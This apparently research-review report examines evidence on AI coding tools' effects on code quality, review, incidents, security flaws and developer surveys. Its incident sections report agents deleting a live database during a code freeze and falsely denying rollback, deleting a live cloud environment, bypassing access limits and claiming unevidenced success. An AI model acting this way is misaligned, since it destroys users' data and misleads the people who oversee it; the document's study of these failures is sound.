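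Differences in how people use the tools may explain much of the gap in reverts. A developer normally reviews Codex's work before opening a pull request, so poor work may never reach the project. Devin opens pull requests from its own account. Many of the Codex pull requests also came from repositories outside the human sample. Kraishan looked for reverts in the history of each pull request's most-changed file, so some of the reverts may have undone someone else's work. Claude Code's higher rate of security warnings may partly reflect the size of its pull requests, since longer changes have more places for problems.

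Kraishan, Rahman, Sawada and Agarwal and their colleagues all used AIDev, a public dataset of agent pull requests, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate data. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies based on AIDev still reach opposite conclusions about the size of agents' changes, how often projects accept them and how much review they need, depending on which agents and repositories they include. AIDev's pull requests date from late 2024 to the summer of 2025, so these results describe agents that are now several generations old.

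Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, propose a way around the problem of unlabelled AI code. They plan to have agents fix problems that developers fixed before 2021, when AI assistants were rare, starting from the same code, and then compare the technical debt in the two sets of fixes. The paper is a registered report, which sets out hypotheses and methods in advance, so it contains no results. As with benchmarks built from public projects, the models may have seen the original fixes during training.

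### Changes in code review

*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) reports the most reassuring findings on developers' habits. Awan followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived, and compared them with 228 developers in repositories without agent activity. Developers who worked alongside agents did somewhat more testing, and their coding effort did not fall. Their pull request descriptions became 77% longer, although an agent may have written some of that text.

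Reviews became faster, less detailed and more lenient, but the same happened in the repositories without agents. Awan therefore attributes the change to a wider trend in software development rather than to the agents.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 37% in the later half. Comments on specific lines became about a fifth less common as reviewers gained experience. The rise in approval seems specific to agents' code, because approval of human pull requests in the same repositories fell from 38% in January 2025 to 29% in June.

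Yu and colleagues think reviewers got used to agents' code and stopped checking it as closely. The code may instead have got better and needed fewer comments. The researchers had no measure of code quality, so they can't rule this out.

Awan's comparison may also miss some effects of AI, because a difference-in-differences analysis can't detect a change that reaches both groups at once. At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. Developers elsewhere complain of the same pressure. The company turned to AI reviewers, which checked 84% of pull requests by April 2026, up from about 19%. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%.

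This shift affected everyone's code, whether or not they used AI. Comparing AI users with their colleagues would therefore have shown little effect on review, even though AI had changed it a great deal. AI could also have affected Awan's repositories without agents, where people may still have used chatbots or automated reviewers.

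## Outages, breaches and other cases blamed on AI-written code

As people review less of the code, more of its flaws may reach customers. Several outages and data losses in 2025 and 2026 involved AI tools, and news reports often blamed the AI. That blame is fair only if the answer to three questions is yes:

1. Did an AI tool write the change or carry it out?
2. Did that change cause the failure?
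3. Would a person doing the same work probably have avoided it?

Suppose an online shop's checkout stops working an hour after the shop releases code written by an AI agent. If the cause is a fault at the payment company, the agent's code didn't cause the outage. If the agent's code crashed on an order placed on 29 February, it did cause the outage, but programmers have mishandled leap days for decades. The crash would show that AI can make the same mistake, but it wouldn't show that the shop would have been safer without AI.

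Even the answer to the first question often depends on someone's account. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) searched GitHub for commit messages such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot" and found 914 to inspect by hand. These messages record what a developer believed about the bug, and developers may mention a tool's mistakes more readily than their own. The third question is even harder to answer, because nobody can observe what a person would have done instead.

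### A deleted database on Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was trying out the coding agent on Replit, a website for building and running software. The agent deleted his live database even though he had declared a code freeze and told it several times not to change anything.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data with a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, according to Fortune (2025). But he tried the rollback and got his data back, as the blogger Jack Vanlightly recounts. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public incident monitor, still lists permanent data loss as one of the results. The entry's text is labelled as AI-generated.

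The answer to the first two questions is clearly yes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted the data and wrote that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". The answer to the third is probably also yes, because a contractor told to change nothing would be unlikely to delete a database.

But the agent could do this only because it had access to live data while developing the app. Masad's fixes mostly addressed that problem. Replit separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Software companies kept test and live data apart long before they had AI, because people sometimes run the wrong command too.

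Many reports quoted the agent's explanation. Tom's Hardware, for example, included its statement that it had "panicked instead of thinking". A language model can produce a plausible explanation without any reliable record of why it acted, so its explanation is poor evidence of the cause. The failure came from a command rather than faulty code, so code review would not have caught it.

### Amazon's outages and its review rules

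Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has its own coding agent, Kiro. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro change a live system, and a tool customers use to track their cloud spending stopped working for 13 hours. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people familiar with the matter, who said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

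Amazon blames the outage on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It says the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro normally asks for permission before acting, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It called AI's involvement a coincidence.

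So Amazon mainly disputes the third question. Gizmodo agrees that a person could have made the same mistake but notes that an agent made this one. Deleting and rebuilding is a normal way to repair a test system that nobody depends on, but an engineer might have hesitated to do it to a live one. The engineers also didn't get a second person to approve the changes, which AWS normally requires. Either a more cautious agent or the usual approval might have prevented the outage.

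In *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, Orosz (2026) argues that engineers who let an agent act without limits are responsible for the outage, just as engineers who crash a server by deleting two lines can't blame their text editor. That is a reasonable view of responsibility, but it leaves open whether outages become more common when a company gives agents these permissions. Orosz adds that agents can do damage in ways developers don't expect until it happens.

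A larger dispute followed in March 2026, when Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week. During one, customers couldn't check out or see prices for about six hours. An internal document for a meeting about the problems listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months. Roytburg (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that someone deleted that reference before the meeting. They may have deleted it because it was wrong or merely because it was embarrassing.

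Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The critic at Last Week in AWS mocks the distinction between writing bad code and giving bad advice. By Amazon's account, though, a person made the change, and an engineer who had read the old wiki page directly might have made the same mistake. For the other incidents, outsiders have only Amazon's word. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that the meeting note did not specify which incidents it referred to.

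Accounts of the new review rules also conflict. The note required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to a Financial Times report that Orosz quotes. Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers using AI. Roytburg cites a CNBC report that the senior vice-president in charge planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shopping site. Amazon does confirm that AWS added one safeguard after the December outage, requiring a colleague to review access to production (live) systems.

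### The leaked source code of Claude Code

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code. Critics claimed both that AI had caused the leak and that the leaked code showed how badly AI writes software.

The evidence for the first claim is weak. *VibeGuard* (2026), a paper that proposes security checks for AI-written code, attributes the leak to the packaging configuration, which determines which files go into a release, and finds no fault in the application code. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said the team had missed a manual step in its release process, which would make the leak a human error. AI may have written the configuration too, but nobody has shown that it did.

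The answer to the first question is mostly yes for the second claim. Cherny said in December 2025 that Claude Code had written all of his contributions to the product over the previous month. Tech Trenches' *The Snake That Ate Itself* describes a 3,167-line function with 486 branch points, where the program chooses between paths. One commenter suggested splitting it into eight to ten modules. According to a comment elsewhere in the code, the program sometimes retried a failing operation thousands of times in one session, wasting about 250,000 requests a day. Three lines of code limiting retries were enough to stop this.

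The wasted requests were a real failure, while the long function is a sign of possible trouble later. Some of the essay's other figures don't fit together well. It puts the core code at 64,464 lines but lists three files that total 100,000. It also doesn't compare the product with similar ones written by hand. One reader with 21 years in the industry replied that managers had always been willing to ship poor code and that AI had merely automated the habit.

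The leak shows that a successful product can contain very untidy AI-written code, but not whether Anthropic's engineers would have written tidier code themselves under the same pressure to release quickly.

A company's heavy use of AI doesn't prove that AI wrote a particular bug, though people sometimes assume it does. In early 2026, the Claude website erased the first words users typed if they started before the page had finished loading. Orosz noted that AI wrote about 80% of Anthropic's code and inferred that AI had probably written much of the site. That may be right, but AI could have written much of the site without writing this bug. Anthropic fixed the bug within three days of Orosz's public complaint.

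### The outages of November 2026

By November 2026, many people were ready to suspect AI whenever a large system failed. Within a single week, Microsoft's email and office services went down, a network fault stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, and JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) had outages. In an Associated Press report, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) found no evidence that AI had caused these failures.

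The companies and the government said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, but that doesn't rule out AI-written code. Only Microsoft addressed this directly. It said its outage did not stem from "AI / agents" and blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer. JPMorgan blamed a software bug and Apple an internal update, but neither said who or what had written the code.

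The NSA's outage was indirectly connected to AI. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and organisations were rushing to install patches. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, did not restart properly after this patching. If so, AI contributed to the outage by finding old flaws faster than organisations could safely fix them. This is a downside of AI, but it is not evidence about the quality of AI-written code.

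### Published security flaws traced to AI

Published security flaws leave a better trail than outages, because a public notice, called an advisory, often points to the commit that fixed the flaw. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology use these advisories to look for flaws that AI introduced. Their Vibe Security Radar works like this:

1. It collects public advisories and looks for the commit that fixed each flaw.
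2. It searches the project's history for the earlier commit that introduced the faulty lines.
3. It checks the earlier commit for labels and other traces of 40 AI coding tools.
4. If it finds one, a language model reads both commits and judges whether the earlier one really introduced the flaw.

Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports that the project had found 74 flaws by 20 March 2026 and rated 14 of them critical and 25 high in severity. Four days later, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* listed a total of 78, from 46,831 advisories.

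Dividing 78 by 46,831 gives fewer than 1 in 500, which is not a meaningful estimate of the share of flaws that AI causes. Only 24% of the advisories had a fix that the project could examine. Many of the rest may concern closed-source software, which the method can't cover. Some flaws also go undiscovered for years, so recent advisories include mistakes that people made before coding agents existed.

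Missing labels are another reason for an undercount. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, gives the example of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent with more than 300 advisories. OpenClaw appears to be largely vibe-coded, but most signs of AI are gone, so the team could confirm only about 20 cases. Zhao describes the total as a lower bound. A few of the 78 could also be mistakes, since a small language model does the final check and AI labels do not prove authorship. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of AI's role in fixing flaws, notes that developers supply these labels themselves and that a tool's name can match a person's.

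The count rose from 18 flaws in 2025 to 56 in the first three months of 2026. AI also wrote much more code over that period, so the rise doesn't show that AI-written code became more dangerous per line.

*SWE-chat* (2026) gives a rate instead. Its researchers used a security scanner to count the new warnings from each commit:

| Who wrote the code | New security warnings per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
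| AI, by vibe coding | 0.47 |
| A person and AI together | 0.15 |
| A person alone | 0.12 |

The small gap between the last two rows suggests that human involvement may matter more than whether AI wrote some of the code. However, developers chose how to work, and vibe coders may build more web applications, in which certain warnings are common. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found at least one vulnerability in 91% of the publicly deployed vibe-coded applications it examined. This is worrying, but it doesn't show how many similar hand-written applications would have one.

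### Open-source projects that restrict AI submissions

Some open-source projects have acted without waiting for better data. At the end of January 2026, curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that people were sending in AI-generated reports of flaws that did not exist, and that volunteers spent hours disproving them. He hoped that fewer people would send unchecked reports if there was no reward.

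This restriction applied to reports about curl's code, not to AI-written code. Stenberg objected to unchecked reports because volunteers could spend an afternoon rejecting one that took a minute to produce. He has also praised researchers who used AI tools to find real bugs in curl and checked the results before reporting them.

Other projects have banned AI-generated contributions. Gentoo, a version of Linux, did so in April 2024 over concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, followed in June 2025. Its contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code, and its developers thought nobody could confidently do this for AI output while its copyright status was unsettled. Better models would reduce Gentoo's concern about quality but would not resolve QEMU's legal objection.

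### From single cases to failure rates

One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of failure can happen and is worth guarding against. The Replit deletion, for example, justified keeping agents away from live databases even without a statistical study. Larger collections of cases can also show which kinds of failure people report most.

For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) started with 16,586 problem reports on the GitHub pages of 13 AI coding models and tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures during ordinary use, with no attacker. In 134 of them, the agent destroyed data or code without permission; in 100, it bypassed access limits; and in 86, it claimed without evidence to have done something.

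One report describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small test dataset. The agent did not warn the developer that the database it chose cost $375 a month. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for a system that should have cost about $30.

Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 failures (60%) high or critical in severity. Few people publicly report a small mistake that they fixed in a minute, so this percentage can't be applied to agents' mistakes in general.

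Incident registries have the same bias. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of failures, attacks and security demonstrations involving AI agents of all kinds. In 38 of them, a generative AI system caused a problem without an attacker, and 34 of those led to real harm. A sample of everything that goes wrong would include many more near misses. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, say the registry can't provide failure rates because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident.

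A company could calculate such a rate from its own records. Suppose AI helps with 80% of a company's changes and with 80% of the changes that cause outages. AI-assisted changes would then be no riskier than the others, even though a list of the outages would make them look dangerous. If AI helped with only 40% of all changes but still with 80% of those that cause outages, an AI-assisted change would be six times as likely as any other to cause an outage, though the reason might be that AI was used for harder work. According to The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, Amazon says it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but it has not released data that would let anyone check.

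## What developers say in surveys

Few companies publish the records needed to work out how often AI-assisted changes fail, so much of what outsiders know about everyday work with AI comes from asking developers. Surveys reach tens of thousands of people, including many at companies that no researcher has studied. They are useful for learning what frustrates and worries developers and how widely their opinions vary. They are much less reliable on speed, because developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

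### Trust in AI output

Stack Overflow has asked about AI in its yearly survey since 2023. The 2025 survey ran from 29 May to 23 June, and its results are based on 49,009 responses, according to ADTmag (2026). Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) had 30,903 responses. Our World in Data notes that the samples aren't random, because people who use the site often are more likely to see the survey.

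At first, developers used AI more while trusting it less. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of developers used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, the share who trusted the accuracy of AI output fell from 43% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*, and the share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46%, according to Tech Brew (2025). Stack Overflow says it added a neutral answer in 2025, which makes the two years harder to compare. But a neutral answer should reduce both trust and distrust, so it can't easily explain the rise in distrust.

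Stack Overflow then reported a huge recovery, from 31% with some trust in 2025 to more than 87% in 2026. (Its figure for 2025 is slightly lower than The Decoder's.) The recovery may not be real, because the question had changed. In 2026, Stack Overflow asked "How much do you trust the output from AI tools or AI agents" in your workflow, and most of the possible answers described a condition:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
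|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% includes everyone who trusts AI under any of these conditions. A developer who thinks AI is often wrong and checks every line could have answered "distrust" in 2025 and "trust it when the output is easy to verify" in 2026 without changing their mind. Only about 1 in 15 trusted AI with important decisions.

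Stack Overflow's question about general attitudes to AI is a better guide to the trend. The share of respondents with a favourable view fell from 72% in 2024 to 60% in 2025, then rose slightly to 62% in 2026. The share with an unfavourable view rose from 6% to 20% and then to about 22%. Opinion has hardly changed since 2025, even though the models have improved a great deal.

Developers also say they use AI selectively. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI used it to generate code in areas they knew well and 61% used it for debugging, but only 20% used it to release, run or troubleshoot live systems. Caution with live systems makes sense after cases like the Replit deletion. The preference for familiar code is more surprising, because METR's 2025 trial found AI least helpful there. Developers may accept saving less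 time on familiar code because they can tell when it is wrong.

*AI use rises as developers still value coding skills* (Salivio, 2026) reports on a more recent European survey, with 15,729 responses collected by DevITJobs, a network of job boards. In it, 59% of respondents said they always verify what AI produces, 34% generally trusted it but remained cautious, and 4% trusted it completely. "Always verify" could mean reading every line or just running the program once.

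### Code that is almost right

The most common complaint in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey was AI answers that are "almost right, but not quite". ADTmag reports that 66% of respondents ran into them and 45.2% found debugging AI-generated code more time-consuming.

Code that looks right but contains a mistake can take longer to fix than code that is obviously wrong. If an AI tool writes a refund page for an online shop and the page crashes, the engineer knows within seconds. Suppose instead that the page works, but when a customer paid half the bill with a gift card, it refunds the whole amount to their bank card. The simple tests pass, and nobody may notice the mistake until someone checks the accounts. The engineer then has to find it in code where each line seems reasonable.

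The 66% is the share of developers who have encountered almost-right code, whether every hour or once a month. It doesn't measure how many AI answers have this problem. The figure also dates from when only 31% of respondents used agents. Agents can run tests and correct many of their own mistakes, so developers probably see fewer simple errors now. The remaining errors may be harder to spot because the agent's checks missed them.

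### Speed and stability in Google's DORA surveys

Google's DORA programme (originally DevOps Research and Assessment) has spent more than a decade studying how well teams deliver software. Its best-known measures are four that the journalist Jennifer Riggins lists in Coelho's *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (2026):

- Deployment frequency is how often a team releases changes to users.
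- Lead time is how long a finished change takes to reach them.
- Change failure rate is the share of releases that cause a problem and need a repair.
- Time to restore service is how long the team takes to recover from a failure.

The first two traditionally measure speed, or throughput, and the last two measure stability, though DORA has adjusted its measures over the years. The failure rate is a share of changes, so it can stay the same while the number of failures rises. If a team releases 20 changes a month and two go wrong, its failure rate is 10%. If AI helps it release 60 and six go wrong, the rate is still 10%, but customers face three times as many failures.

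In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% fall in stability and a 1.5% fall in throughput. One likely reason is that AI makes it easy to submit larger changes, which are harder to check. But the estimate came from survey answers, and teams in a hurry might both adopt AI sooner and release more carelessly. When Google Cloud announced the report, it encouraged teams to use the findings as hypotheses for their own experiments.

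*DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) drew on responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals, collected between 13 June and 21 July 2025. Ninety per cent used AI at work. Greater use of AI went with higher throughput, a reversal of the previous year's result, but often "at the cost of stability", as DORA's lead puts it in Harvey (2025), *DORA 2025*.

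The size of that downside is hard to compare with the 7.2%. Harvey told TechTarget that DORA had switched to measuring effects in standard deviations, and that the improvements were real but not huge. The 2025 survey also provides little evidence about agents, since 61% of developers in it had never interacted with one, according to Riggins.

DeBellis and colleagues' main conclusion is that AI acts as an amplifier, helping well-run organisations and worsening the problems of struggling ones. This is plausible, because a team with good automated tests can catch more of an agent's mistakes. But a single survey can't follow the same teams before and after they adopt AI, and well-run teams might have improved faster than struggling ones even without it.

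DORA's May 2026 report on the financial return from AI describes a dip in productivity over the first one to three months, followed by a rise, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). That is nearly the opposite of the early jump and quick fade that He and colleagues found in open-source projects that adopted Cursor. The settings may explain the difference. A volunteer can start coding with Cursor right away, while a company may have to train its staff and change how it tests and reviews code before it benefits.

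In September 2026, DORA announced that it would not run its annual survey that year or publish a 2026 edition of its main report (Circei, 2026, *DORA Is Pausing the Survey*). It wants to do more interviews and observation, and to work faster than a yearly survey allows. The series has therefore stopped just as agents became routine, and it has no comparable figures for teams that use them every day. Other researchers could still repeat the survey, because DORA's *Survey Questions* gives the wording used in 2025.

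### Why code review becomes a bottleneck

If five engineers at the online shop each open four pull requests a week, and each one takes a colleague half an hour to read, the team spends ten hours a week on review, or two hours per person. If each engineer opens twelve with agents, and these are twice as long and take twice as long to read, review takes 60 hours a week, or twelve per person. If each engineer can spare only six hours, the team will review half of the pull requests and its queue will grow by 30 every week.

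The team can let code changes wait, review them less carefully, or have AI do some of the reviewing, as the company that He and colleagues studied did.

Each pull request can also be harder to review, because nobody on the team wrote the code. If a reviewer asks why an odd-looking line is there, an engineer who wrote the change by hand can explain it, but one who submitted an agent's work may have to reread the code first. People also find bugs more slowly in unfamiliar code, as Oertel and colleagues' experiment showed.

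Several reports from the autumn of 2026 describe delays after the code is written, but disagree about where they occur. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that a survey by the research firm Coleman Parkes found that the main bottleneck had moved to debugging, understanding code and maintenance. The survey was run for Undo, which sells software that looks for the causes of bugs. In Develocity's *A Model of the AI-Native SDLC*, founder Hans Dockter puts the bottleneck in verification, review and release. Develocity sells tools that speed up building and testing software.

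Each company found the bottleneck close to the step its own product is meant to improve. They may still be right, since a company that sees many customers struggling with debugging has good reason to build a tool for it. But their reports are weaker evidence than He and colleagues' review records, in which the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled.

In his essay, Dockter also predicts that if verification, review and release catch up with coding, the bottleneck will move to deciding what to build. Later surveys could test this, because a team in that position would have short review queues and plenty of working software, but not enough good ideas for features.

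Spotify's experience suggests that companies can merge more code changes if they also change the rest of their development process. Spotify says AI-assisted development more than doubled the number of changes it merged each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). It says it responded by reviewing its quality controls, including tests, monitoring of live systems and the ability to undo releases.

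### Conflicting reports of time saved

Surveys conflict on whether AI saves developers more time than it used to. In Atlassian's 2026 survey, 26% of developers said AI saved them ten or more hours a week, down from 68% a year earlier, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). But DX's *AI in engineering* (2026) reports that developers save more time with AI every quarter. Atlassian and DX both sell products to software teams.

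It seems unlikely that AI became so much less useful in a year when the models improved so quickly. Atlassian may have reached different people the second time. Developers may also have changed what they compare AI with. New users remember doing the same work by hand, but someone who has used an assistant for two years may treat the assistant's speed as normal and mainly notice the time spent correcting its work. Only 28% of respondents in the Atlassian survey noticed much less friction in their work than before AI. Engineering leaders said they spent more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did.

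The usual alternative is to count output, which many developers don't fully trust either. In JetBrains' *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025), which surveyed 24,534 developers from April to June 2025, 66% didn't believe or weren't sure that current measures reflected their real contribution. JetBrains warns that, even after weighting, the results may lean towards users of its products.

### METR's survey of value and speed

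Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and published the results in May. It tried to improve on questions about time saved by asking separately about speed and about the value of their work, meaning what they, their team or their leadership would find valuable.

An increase in speed can differ a lot from an increase in the value of the work. Suppose a researcher uses AI to finish her usual four weeks of work in three, then spends the spare week making charts that would have taken five weeks by hand. She has done nine weeks' work in four, so by one measure AI has made her more than twice as fast. But if nobody needs the charts, the value of her month's work has hardly changed.

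The answers followed that pattern, with a median of 3 times for speed. METR asked about current value in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times:

- One question was how many months it would have taken to produce equally valuable work without AI.
- Another was how many copies of the person, without AI, their team would need to hire as a replacement.
- The third was about the fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

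Answers to the first and third questions should match. Someone who says last month's work would have taken them two months without AI should also say they would have produced half as much value without it. METR found a meaningful gap between the answers, which suggests that many people find these questions hard.

On one version of the question, the median respondent estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. If people exaggerate by about the same proportion each time, the increase is more trustworthy than either estimate. But respondents gave all three answers in one sitting, so anyone who thinks AI has improved quickly would tend to give a lower figure for 2025, whatever they would have said at the time.

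METR gives several reasons to doubt that the gains are as large as reported. One is that its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group it examined. They may have adjusted their answers to account for the overconfidence seen in METR's earlier trial, or adjusted them too much. AI may also help less with the work they do, or they may be less able to switch to tasks where it helps a lot. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, which would mean that other people's answers are too high.

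METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. It found public results of their work for only two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was somewhat suspicious of two more because their descriptions didn't fit what it thought agents could do. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected that the gain was in quantity rather than value. The other two gave too little information to judge.

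The sample is another weakness. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, while the response rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. People excited about AI may have been more likely to answer. Respondents who used AI more reported larger gains, but this doesn't show that using it more would help others, because people who benefit more from AI have more reason to use it.

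The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. This suggests that people value the tools, but METR considers it weak evidence of productivity. Employers get most of the benefit when an employee produces more, and people might also pay to avoid tedious work. METR still thinks averages as high as those in its survey could be right, but suspects that people would give lower answers if they thought about the questions longer.

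### Learners and junior developers

Views of AI have worsened faster among people learning to program than among developers as a whole. In Stack Overflow's surveys, the share of learners using AI rose from 63% in 2024 to 73% in 2025, but the share with a favourable view fell from 72% to 53%, and the share with an unfavourable view rose from 6% to 26%. The share who trusted AI's accuracy fell from 49% to 37%, though the new neutral answer option may explain some of that drop.

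Stack Overflow thinks the novelty wore off as students got wrong or confusing answers. Beginners might find these especially frustrating because they know less and so have a harder time checking them. In 2025, 44% of learners said they did not plan to use agents, compared with 38% of all respondents. In a smaller Stack Overflow poll in April 2026, 38% of students used agents daily, almost the same share as among developers. The samples differ, but many students seem to have started using agents despite their doubts.

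Junior developers don't appear to be learning from AI alone. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) suggests that early- and mid-career developers may turn to AI first, while experienced developers still start with technical documentation. Only 1% of respondents used AI as their sole source, and distrust of its results was the main obstacle to learning with it. Checking other sources may protect against some of the learning losses seen in experiments, but the poll can't show whether it does because it didn't test what respondents had learned.

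Concern about understanding code extends beyond beginners. Computing's *Stack Overflow developer survey identifies “trust gap” in AI development tools* reports that developers in the 2025 survey gave wanting to understand their code fully as one reason for still asking a person for help. In the DevITJobs survey, 82% of respondents said programming is still worth learning, including 22% who thought it worthwhile alongside AI tools, while 5% said AI had made it no longer worth the effort.

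Respondents to the same survey were less optimistic about juniors' chances of finding a first job. While 28% said AI makes it easier for junior developers to compete, 49% said it makes it harder. The respondents were IT professionals in general, so the answers partly reflect established workers' views of juniors' prospects. AI is not the only obstacle, since 77% said employers already ask for too much experience for entry-level jobs.

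In both 2024 and 2025, only 15% of learners surveyed by Stack Overflow were worried about AI replacing jobs, and the share who were not worried rose from 58% to 64%. Anxiety may have grown since then. The share of DevITJobs respondents who thought AI could take over their job within five years rose from 18% in 2024 to 21% in 2025 and 28% in 2026. Veronica Cekala, who works for the job board, says people should worry just as much about where future experienced developers will come from if fewer juniors get a start.

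## What AI labs report about their own code and engineers

Engineers at AI labs get new models first and use them for most of their work, so the downsides of relying on AI may appear there earlier than elsewhere. The labs also have records that survey researchers lack, including the code, the sessions in which AI wrote it and the causes of past failures. But the labs sell coding assistants and decide which records to publish.

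### Anthropic's study of its own staff

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their work with Claude, interviewed 53 of them, and ran an automated analysis of 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts. It published the results that December as *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). Its best models when it ran the survey were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which are now several generations old.

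In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to it. The lowest of the five possible answers was 0–20%, so engineers who could delegate nothing gave the same answer as those who could delegate a fifth of their work. The survey also didn't define "fully delegate", so some people may have counted only work that needed no checking, while others may have included work that needed a quick look.

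The interviews explain the low figure better. Engineers usually checked Claude's work, especially when it was complex or a mistake would have serious consequences. They preferred to hand over tasks that were boring or easy to verify, and temporary code whose quality didn't matter. They mostly made design decisions themselves.

The survey also asked how Claude affected the time people spent on each kind of task. On average, it saved them a little time, but the answers clustered at opposite ends, with some people spending much longer when they used Claude. Several explained that they had to debug and clean up its code, including one who would sometimes "vibe code myself into a corner". Others needed extra effort to understand code they hadn't written.

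Some of the extra time was well spent. One person kept going with problems they would once have abandoned, and another tested their work more thoroughly. About 8.6% of the Claude Code tasks were small fixes that engineers would normally put off, such as restructuring code to make it easier to maintain. The study didn't measure whether these fixes removed more technical debt than Claude's other code added.

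### Less incidental learning and mentoring

Engineers worried about losing what they used to learn by accident. Someone tracking down a difficult bug reads a lot of documentation and code that turns out to be irrelevant, and gradually learns how the whole system works. Claude often goes straight to the problem, so the engineer fixes the bug without reading that other material. Another engineer used to explore every setting of a new tool and could answer colleagues' questions about it from memory, but now has to ask AI.

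People also asked one another fewer questions. One employee estimated that 80% to 90% of their questions now went to Claude. About half of those interviewed said collaboration in their team hadn't changed, but others said they talked to colleagues less, and several saw an effect on mentoring. One senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came to them with questions less often, but said those colleagues got better answers and learned faster.

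Juniors who get less mentoring may therefore not learn less, at least about questions they know to ask. But if a junior engineer asks Claude why a test fails and the real problem is a poor design, a senior colleague might have noticed the design problem. Like Cekala of DevITJobs, Deseret News (2025) warns that losing this kind of apprenticeship could eventually leave companies short of senior engineers.

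### The paradox of supervision

Anthropic says losing coding skills matters partly because engineers need those skills to check Claude's work, a problem it calls the paradox of supervision. One security engineer recalled a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior engineer might propose. Seeing the danger took experience, which the engineer had gained before Claude could do the work.

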